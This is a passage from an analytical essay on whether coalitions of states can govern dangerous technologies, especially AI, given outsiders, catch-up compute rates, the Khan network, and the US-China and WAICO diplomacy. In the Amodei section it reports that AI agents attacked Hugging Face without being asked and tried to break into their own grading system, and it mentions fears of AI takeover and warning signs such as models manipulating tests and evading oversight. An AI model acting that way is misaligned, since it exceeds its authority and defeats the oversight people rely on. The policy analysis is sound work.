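These figures assume that the states' risks are independent. They would not be if all the states used the same technology and nobody knew how dangerous it was. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case each state has a 10% chance of disaster every year. Each state's risk in the first year is still 1%, but the world's risk is 10% with 100 capable states and 8.8% with twenty. Total risk is much lower than before, but the club removes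 very little of it, because if the technology is dangerous, twenty states are nearly as likely to cause a disaster as 100.

Bostrom similarly argues that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few of them it would take to do it.

The states that refuse to join may also be the careless ones. If the 80 members each had a risk of 0.1% before they joined, and the other 20 each had a risk of 4.6%, the average would still be 1%. The club would then reduce the yearly risk only from 64% to 61%. A coalition gains more by recruiting one careless state that could cause a disaster than by recruiting many careful ones.

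### How soon could outsiders catch up in AI?

The number of capable states can also grow. In AI it grows partly because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times as much compute as a non-member has. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes in

ln 100 / ln r years.

The draft treaty on superintelligence relied on an estimate of about threefold a year, from research published in 2024. That research covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first main stage of training. In December 2025, two groups published higher figures.

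In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much ability extra compute alone adds, and attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

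The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), measured how quickly developers catch up with abilities others have already reached. For each level of ability, the team tracked the smallest amount of compute used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and the weighted average was nearly sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the estimate measures | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
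|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Progress among leading models | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | Catching up, median | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and stages of training. Catching up is also easier than being first, because once a capable model exists, other developers know that the goal is achievable and can use the model's answers to train a smaller one.

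None of these rates is well established. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the results for different levels of ability range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The essay's overall forecast for the next year is twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold. A commenter on the essay called its method unreliable but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold.

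The slower rates are the better guide for a dangerous system that nobody has built, because outsiders have no finished model to learn from. The faster rates become relevant once somebody has built it, so a club that lets its own companies develop such a system would shorten the time outsiders need to build one, even if it kept every chip from them.

The calculation also assumes that the non-member's compute stays the same and that it can use each new method immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. At that rate, a non-member that could keep buying chips would close the gap in 3.4 years instead of 4.2. But progress would slow if the leading countries stopped doing or publishing the research. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the gap would take over 11 years to close.

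Outsiders don't need to train a model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, so it may be seven or eight months.

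That is still much shorter than any of the catch-up times in the table. These are averages of general ability, so they don't measure how quickly open models gain a particular dangerous skill. But where the risk is misuse of AI, a member that lets its companies publish the weights of dangerous models can undo a club's work as thoroughly as any non-member.

### Khan's centrifuges and North Korea's missiles

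A non-member can also spread a technology to other states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company that served the uranium-enrichment firm Urenco. He returned to Pakistan with designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and he knew who supplied the parts. Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its own bombs. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

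Libya ordered a whole enrichment plant and received plans for a bomb. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, trading companies in Dubai handled shipments, and businessmen from Switzerland, Germany and South Africa helped. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

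The Khan network shows that a single state outside the supplier rules can become a supplier itself. Much of the network's work also took place in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa, which all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group by the time of the Libyan deal. But copied designs were not enough for quick success. After years of buying, Libya still had no working enrichment plant. Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers and more time, both went on to enrich uranium.

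North Korea sold Scud-type missiles, or help in making them, to countries including Egypt, Iran, Libya, Syria and Yemen. Its larger Nodong missile became the basis for Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3. The missile club probably made this business more profitable, because buyers its members had refused had few other suppliers. A club that excludes a poor state capable of making dangerous technology may leave that state with little else to sell.

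Chips are harder to copy than centrifuges or Scud missiles, but a trained AI model is much easier to copy than any of them. A non-member that obtained a model could sell copies to any number of buyers without manufacturing or shipping anything.

### Companies that leave or lobby

Companies and researchers can also help non-members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that member states might secretly move forbidden research to places that inspectors can't visit. Frontier AI depends on a fairly small number of researchers, so even a few who moved abroad could considerably help a weaker project.

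Companies that stay in a country may lobby its government not to join the club. Safety rules would cost them money, while competitors in non-member states could offer the same services more cheaply. Companies already outside the club have a further reason to lobby, because they could make huge profits from a powerful system but would not pay for most of the damage if it went wrong.

The team's main answer to cheap competition is for members to ban AI services from non-member countries. Whether the ban gives a company reason to want its country to join depends on the size of the club. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and obeying the rules would cost it 10. If 60 of its earnings come from club members, it would rather pay 10 than lose 60, so it has a reason to support joining. If only 5 come from members, it would rather lose the 5 and lobby against joining. A new club is therefore most exposed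 to lobbying when it is small.

To stop research from moving outside the club, the team would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned work anywhere. Members would also pay AI developers to move into safer research, making them more expensive for a rogue project to hire. The payments seem more practical. A government can prosecute a company that finances a foreign laboratory, but a broad ban on teaching and publishing would be hard to reconcile with free speech. It could also frighten away the researchers best able to warn officials about secret projects.

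### Payments, access and denial

Offering outsiders something they want is the least dangerous way to deal with them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes letting countries that join use the coalition's computers for beneficial purposes. Richer members would also help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring. This could be a good bargain for most countries, which have no realistic prospect of building a frontier model and so would give up little by promising not to.

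A government that wants the dangerous technology for its own security is harder to satisfy. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, but meanwhile North Korea also sought enrichment technology, partly from Khan. In 2000 it asked the United States for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, and the United States refused. Paying might have been better than accepting the exports, but it could also have encouraged other governments to start a dangerous programme and ask for money to end it.

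If a state refuses to join, members can deny it what it needs to develop the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent is to prevent their spread and set rules for their use. They warn that this approach may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Denying chips to small states should work for a while, since none of them could soon replace the whole supply chain. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that could not buy new ones would slowly fall behind. But the coalition's task gets harder each year as training requires less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If the number needed fell threefold each year, about 1,000 would have been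 enough in 2024. At the same rate, a developer would need only about 120 in 2026. Members would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually there would be too many groups to monitor.

Denying access to materials fails completely when a weapon can be made from ordinary ones, as in Bostrom's example of bombs made from glass and batteries, because nobody can keep them from everyone who might misuse them. Much of the equipment for growing pathogens is nearly as common.

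### Stopping a project by force

Interdiction means stopping a shipment or a project by seizing, disabling or destroying it. Seizing goods at sea is the mildest form, but it needs a legal basis. In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because it found no legal grounds to keep the missiles. The next year it helped launch the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop such shipments.

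Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium. In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor that North Korea had helped to build, and Syria did not rebuild it. A computer worm called Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

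Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, if sanctions failed to stop a state from building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers and then seize or disable its hardware. Large data centres are easy targets, but attacking one could start a war, perhaps with a nuclear-armed state. The team also recognises that other states might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted an attack would succeed.

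Members might also attack the wrong target. Suppose non-members have 100 large data centres and one houses a secret, forbidden project. Intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of identifying it, but they also wrongly suspect 5% of the others. On average they would suspect about six data centres, about five of which had no such project. Members would need inspections or much better evidence before they used force, and the government running the project could use the delay to finish it.

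### Defences and the value of delay

Defences that limit damage work whether a member or a non-member causes the outbreak. In the earlier example, twenty outsiders each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If better disease surveillance and vaccines could contain nine out of ten outbreaks before they became catastrophic, each state's annual risk would fall to 0.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would fall from 87% to 18%, even if none of the twenty joined the club or became more careful.

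A club can make such defences more likely to arrive in time. Suppose scientists need three years to develop one. With 100 capable states outside any club, the world would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that time. With 20 outside, it would have a 55% chance. The club would therefore make survival over those three years 11 times as likely, even though it looked almost useless over ten years.

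Bostrom also argues for delay. A new technology may at first need rare skills or special equipment, so governments can screen the few people able to use it while preparing other protections. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to those that protect against them. But delay only helps if people use the time to prepare. If a club held back an outsider for four years without developing a defence, it would face the same danger at the end, possibly from more states.

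### Which risks can a club still reduce?

| Risk | Can members win over or deter outsiders? | Can they deny them the means? | Can defences limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Many states, but not terrorists | Yes, for years | Hardly |
| Engineered pathogens | States, but not terrorists | Only partly | Yes, if the response is fast |
| Solar geoengineering | Often | No | Partly, because the cooling fades |
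| AI misuse | Many states, but not criminals | Only until a model spreads | Often, especially against cyberattacks |
| Loss of control of AI | Most states far from the frontier | Yes, for now | Probably not |

A few small outsiders are least likely to undo the work of a club that protects nuclear material. The Khan network did serious damage, but its customers needed years and large factories, which gave other governments time to find them. With solar geoengineering, a small outsider could act quickly, but it would have to keep flying aircraft openly while larger economies threatened its trade.

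A club can't rely on denying outsiders the ability to misuse pathogens or AI, because copies of models and knowledge of viruses spread too easily. It should still slow that spread, but it should also put much of its effort into vaccines, disease surveillance and secure computers, and share them with non-members.

Loss of control leaves the least room for error, because defences may fail completely against an AI system more capable than its opponents. Small states outside the club remain manageable as long as frontier models need thousands of chips that those states can't make. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted development but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Withholding chips from that developer could lengthen the delay, but researchers would still have to learn how to control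 such systems before the delay ended.

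## Can a club work without a major power?

A club can keep a small state from building a frontier model for years by refusing to sell it chips. The same refusal slows China much less, and members could hardly use it against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. A club that lacks either China or the United States can still reduce some misuse of AI and slow its spread to smaller states, but it can't prevent loss of control unless the missing country also restrains its own AI development.

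### Why one large outsider is different

A major power left out of a club can build the technology itself. China already makes AI chips, and President Trump said in November 2026 that if Americans don't sell it theirs, "they'll make them themselves" (quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The gap in AI models is much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused, which is a better guide than the chip gap to how long a club without China could wait.

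A large state can also resist penalties, as China did over missiles. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for selling missile technology to Pakistan. It lifted them after China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, then imposed new ones in 1993 over further sales. China made a firmer promise in 1994, published its own export control list in 2002 and applied to join the regime in 2004, but members doubted its controls and didn't admit it. The sanctions won promises and some new rules, but not reliable compliance. They also concerned only China's sales abroad, and a government would probably concede much less if the penalties were aimed at its own frontier AI programme.

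Large states can also retaliate. During its trade war with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries need. In November 2026 shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The last difference is that a major power can found a rival club. Suppose a country gains 10 from joining an American-led club and loses 4 by meeting its safety rules. It joins because it is 6 better off. If China then offers membership of a club worth 7 with no such rules, and the country can't belong to both, it will choose China's. The first club would have to raise its reward above 11 or weaken its rules.

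In one respect, a single large country outside the club is easier to deal with than twenty small ones. Members have only one government to persuade, and that government can control its own developers if it chooses to.

### When restraint pays

Suppose a club of states and one major power outside it must each decide whether to slow their own AI development. In each cell, the first number is the club's payoff and the second is the outsider's.

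| | Outsider holds back | Outsider races |
|---|---|---|
| Club holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Club races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the outsider holds back, the club gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing, because racing brings an advantage but also a risk of losing control. If the outsider races, the club gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each side therefore does best by copying the other. Both would prefer to hold back together, but with these numbers the club should hold back only if it thinks the outsider is more likely than not to do so.

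The problem is worse if leaders think that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3. Each side then races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1. Convincing evidence that developers could lose control of what they build would lower the value leaders place on racing alone and make them less tempted to race.

### Amodei's plan to start with democracies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He believed AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets without being asked to and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could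 take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Under Amodei's plan, each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democracies would also agree on common safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of these limits, probably because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. Amodei says the steps don't have to come strictly in that order.

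He thinks companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead, and the coalition he proposed in June would protect that lead by denying chips to adversaries. A club with a lead loses less by holding back alone. If it would stay ahead for a while even against an outsider that raced, its payoff from holding back alone might be 2 instead of 0. It would then do better to hold back whatever the outsider did.

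But the lead shrinks while the club holds back. If members are six months ahead and slow to half their usual speed, an outsider at full speed catches up after 12 months, which gives the members six extra months for safety work. If chip controls slow the outsider to three quarters of its usual speed, it takes 24 months to catch up, and the members gain a year. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, a six-month lead would not provide enough time by itself. Even strong chip controls would only just provide the minimum he hopes for, and gaining more time would require an agreement with China.

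Chip controls may also make that agreement harder to reach. If both sides hold back while the club is ahead, the outsider stays behind, perhaps permanently. Holding back together might then be worth only 2 to the outsider instead of 4, so it would rather race, which is worth 3. The democracies could offer to relax the controls in exchange for the outsider's restraint, but they would then lose some of the lead that made it safe for them to slow down.

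### Ryan's case against a closed coalition

Jordan Ryan, who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, thinks that starting with democracies is a mistake. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) responds to Amodei's June proposal, but most of its objections also apply to the September plan. Ryan argues that a closed coalition will struggle to verify compliance because it can't see what happens in the countries it excludes. He also argues that it will lack legitimacy because people who must follow the rules, or who could suffer from an accident, had no part in writing them. Developing countries with weak hospitals and poor cyberdefences are especially exposed, yet he finds that Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. He adds that a coalition that bases its authority on democracy weakens its claim to that authority when it shuts others out.

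Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central role in setting standards for tests and reports. A body that no single coalition controls would have the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

Verification is a good reason to include China, because evaluators inside American companies can't find out what a Chinese laboratory is doing. It isn't a reason to include every state, since most have no frontier developer to inspect. Legitimacy is a better reason to include those states. Smugglers appear to have moved chips through Malaysia, for example, and a government is more likely to help stop such trade if it had a say in the rules.

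Ryan's main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which he says governments designed for rivals as well as friends. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, but they did not let those inspectors count their warheads. They limited their own missiles through a separate agreement in 1972, and checked compliance by satellite. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using a broad institution to stop a technology from spreading, and a smaller agreement to restrain the countries that already have it.

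He also raises the objection that governments failed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, and he responds that they should start designing inspections earlier. That is good advice even for governments that prefer a small club, because a pact between two rivals would need many of the same inspection methods.

### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, wants to deal with China directly. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She expects the two governments to keep disagreeing about privacy, censorship and military AI. But she thinks they could agree to prevent the loss of control of systems that can copy themselves,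 evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon, because neither would benefit from it.

Wagman would have both sides agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. The signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in computing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Like the conditional treaty described earlier, this agreement could attract governments that doubt the danger.

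She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be likely enough to be noticed, and to leave the cheat sufficiently worse off when it is, that complying makes more sense. In the table, suppose again that racing alone is worth 5, so both governments are tempted to cheat. If one cheats and the other notices, both race and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of detection is below a quarter. If a government expected racing alone to give it a decisive advantage worth 13, deterring it would take a chance of detection above three quarters.

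This pact would avoid a common weakness of clubs, which is that members are often reluctant to punish a cheater because doing so hurts them too. The punishment here is to start racing again, which each government would want to do anyway once it knew its rival was racing. But the threat deters cheating only if the other government would find out before the cheater has won.

Some of Wagman's warning signs are also hard to see from outside. Satellites can help reveal an unusual increase in computing, because it requires buildings and power. But the share of research done by AI appears only in a company's internal records, and a government could hide it or define it differently. The pact would have to depend mainly on signs that both sides could observe, at least until they admitted inspectors.

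### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to American-led groups by founding its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among them. According to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry later counted 38 founding members and said China was the first to ratify.

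Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November 2026. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian business report, gives the same date for the agreement itself, but that may be the decree's date. Members have held a first meeting in Beijing.

WAICO's founders say they want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, but they put most emphasis on development. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared China's plan for WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored how strongly each one stressed sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its scores for rights and safety. WAICO got +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. They found that no existing organisation combined membership open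 to any state, no test of political values and a focus on development. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wrote in June 2026, before WAICO was founded, so they were scoring what China had announced, and they say it was not yet settled who would fund WAICO or make its decisions.

WAICO is open to any state, so it is not a club in the sense used here, but it can still compete with one. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Members also plan to share technology and run joint research. Published descriptions of the agreement mention no duty to test frontier models or to stop training a dangerous one, so joining requires little of a government. That could attract governments that find an American-led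 club too demanding or expect it to reject them.

The new organisation, WAICO, also gives states a place to oppose technology controls. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the Beijing meeting called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, and warned against technological restrictions. Iran also proposed that WAICO set up a department for AI ethics. Members could in time use WAICO to agree on safety rules, which China would be well placed to propose. A safety rule that applied to Chinese developers would be valuable whichever organisation adopted it.

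### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Meanwhile, China has been talking to the United States about AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that in 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

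The two presidents went further when Xi visited Washington in September. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives a similar account from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, though the ministry avoided Trump's term for AI. The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each government would have to disclose.

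Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This sounds broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance or which operations the new understanding covers.

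Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. This was a notable change, since he had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Neither side has announced a limit on training or agreed to admit inspectors.

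The rivalry has continued. An American rule further restricting China's access to AI chips took effect the day the presidents met. China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to that month's new restrictions. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thinks China's goal is to stall and keep talking.

He may be right, but talks can be useful even if they start slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that August. The hotline showed that the two governments could make a practical arrangement while they were still enemies, though it didn't cause the ban. An AI channel would help most in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, if each government had to work out quickly whether the other had ordered it.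 But a channel only helps if both governments answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Middle powers without either giant

Middle powers may get tired of waiting and act without the United States or China. The Kyoto Protocol shows how little this can achieve when the largest countries cause most of the harm. It went ahead without the United States and set no limits on China's emissions. The countries that still had targets formally met them, partly by buying credits, but world emissions kept rising. Middle powers would achieve even less by stopping their own frontier AI projects, because they have few of them.

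Such a group would need to influence American and Chinese developers. Besides restricting access to its customers, it could restrict the supply of chips. The Netherlands could stop selling new lithography machines, and South Korea could stop selling memory chips. A ban on new machines would take years to have much effect, because factories could keep using the ones they had. Withholding spare parts and repairs would affect those factories sooner.

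Two earlier disputes suggest that such threats are hard to use. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Japan dominated the supply, but South Korean factories kept running while companies found other sellers or made more at home. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers warned they would run short of basic chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

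ASML's machines are much harder to replace than Japan's chemicals. But the machines contain American technology, and most of the countries that could join such a group rely on the United States for their defence. They could more plausibly threaten to withhold supplies to keep a place in negotiations than actually withhold them.

Countries with cheap energy could try to set safety conditions for hosting American data centres, but Trump may remove even this leverage. In November he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for those that try.

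Middle powers may have more influence by preparing ways to check compliance with an agreement. In 1976 Sweden proposed that a group of scientists work out how seismometers could detect underground nuclear tests. The group's work became a basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. That treaty is still not in force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A group of middle powers could develop ways to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, and offer inspectors who work for neither the United States nor China. This would cost little and help both Wagman's pact and Ryan's broader institution.

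### Do clubs grow into wider regimes?

A club without China might still be a good start if China joined later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended this order in 1998, with the keenest states writing the rule first. In the earlier example of laboratory visits, A and B could agree on six a year without C, but only two if C helped to write the rule. C could join later, once it was willing to accept six. A consensus requirement, which stops the Wassenaar Arrangement from adding items to its lists, would then prevent C from lowering the number unless A and B agreed.

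This works only if outsiders become more willing to accept the rule over time. The opposing argument is that exclusion makes them less willing, because an excluded power invests in its own industry and looks for other partners, needs the club less each year, and comes to see the rules as a weapon against it. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as a case of "competitive regime creation", the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's term for building new institutions to contest existing ones. American chip controls may have encouraged this, since China launched its first global AI initiative a year after the broad controls of 2022. But China had wanted to help write the rules for AI long before then, so the controls are probably only part of the reason.

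The world trade system is the best example of a club that widened. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which later became the World Trade Organization. China was one of them, but its Nationalist government withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland to the Communists. The Soviet Union stayed out and formed its own economic bloc, which lasted until 1991. Communist China applied to return in 1986 and joined the WTO in 2001 as its 143rd member. It had to cut tariffs, open more of its economy and accept some conditions that existing members did not face.

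That largely supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because the club grew without relaxing its main rules for the newcomer. After two decades of market reform, China already wanted foreign customers, so the club rewarded a change that was under way. But with so many members, the WTO could hardly agree on anything stricter. Members began a new round of talks a month before China joined and never completed it as planned. The United States also complained for years that China kept subsidising its state companies. An AI club that expanded and then stopped agreeing would soon have outdated rules, because a compute limit needs regular revision, whereas a tariff rule can stay useful for decades.

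COCOM, the Cold War embargo club, never expanded to include its main target, the Soviet Union, because that would have defeated the club's purpose. The embargo slowed Soviet computing, although the Soviet Union copied American machines and companies sometimes broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped make quieter submarine propellers. The embargo is hard to blame for Soviet hostility, since the Cold War began before COCOM did.

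The embargo also didn't stop the Soviet Union from making arms agreements with the countries that imposed it, including the 1972 limits on missiles and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. This is encouraging for governments that want to keep chips from China while negotiating with it about loss of control, because they could do both without admitting China to the chip club or getting it to approve of the club. However, the Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles only after it had roughly caught up with the United States. If China also refuses limits that would keep it behind, the democracies may have to choose between a larger lead and an earlier agreement.
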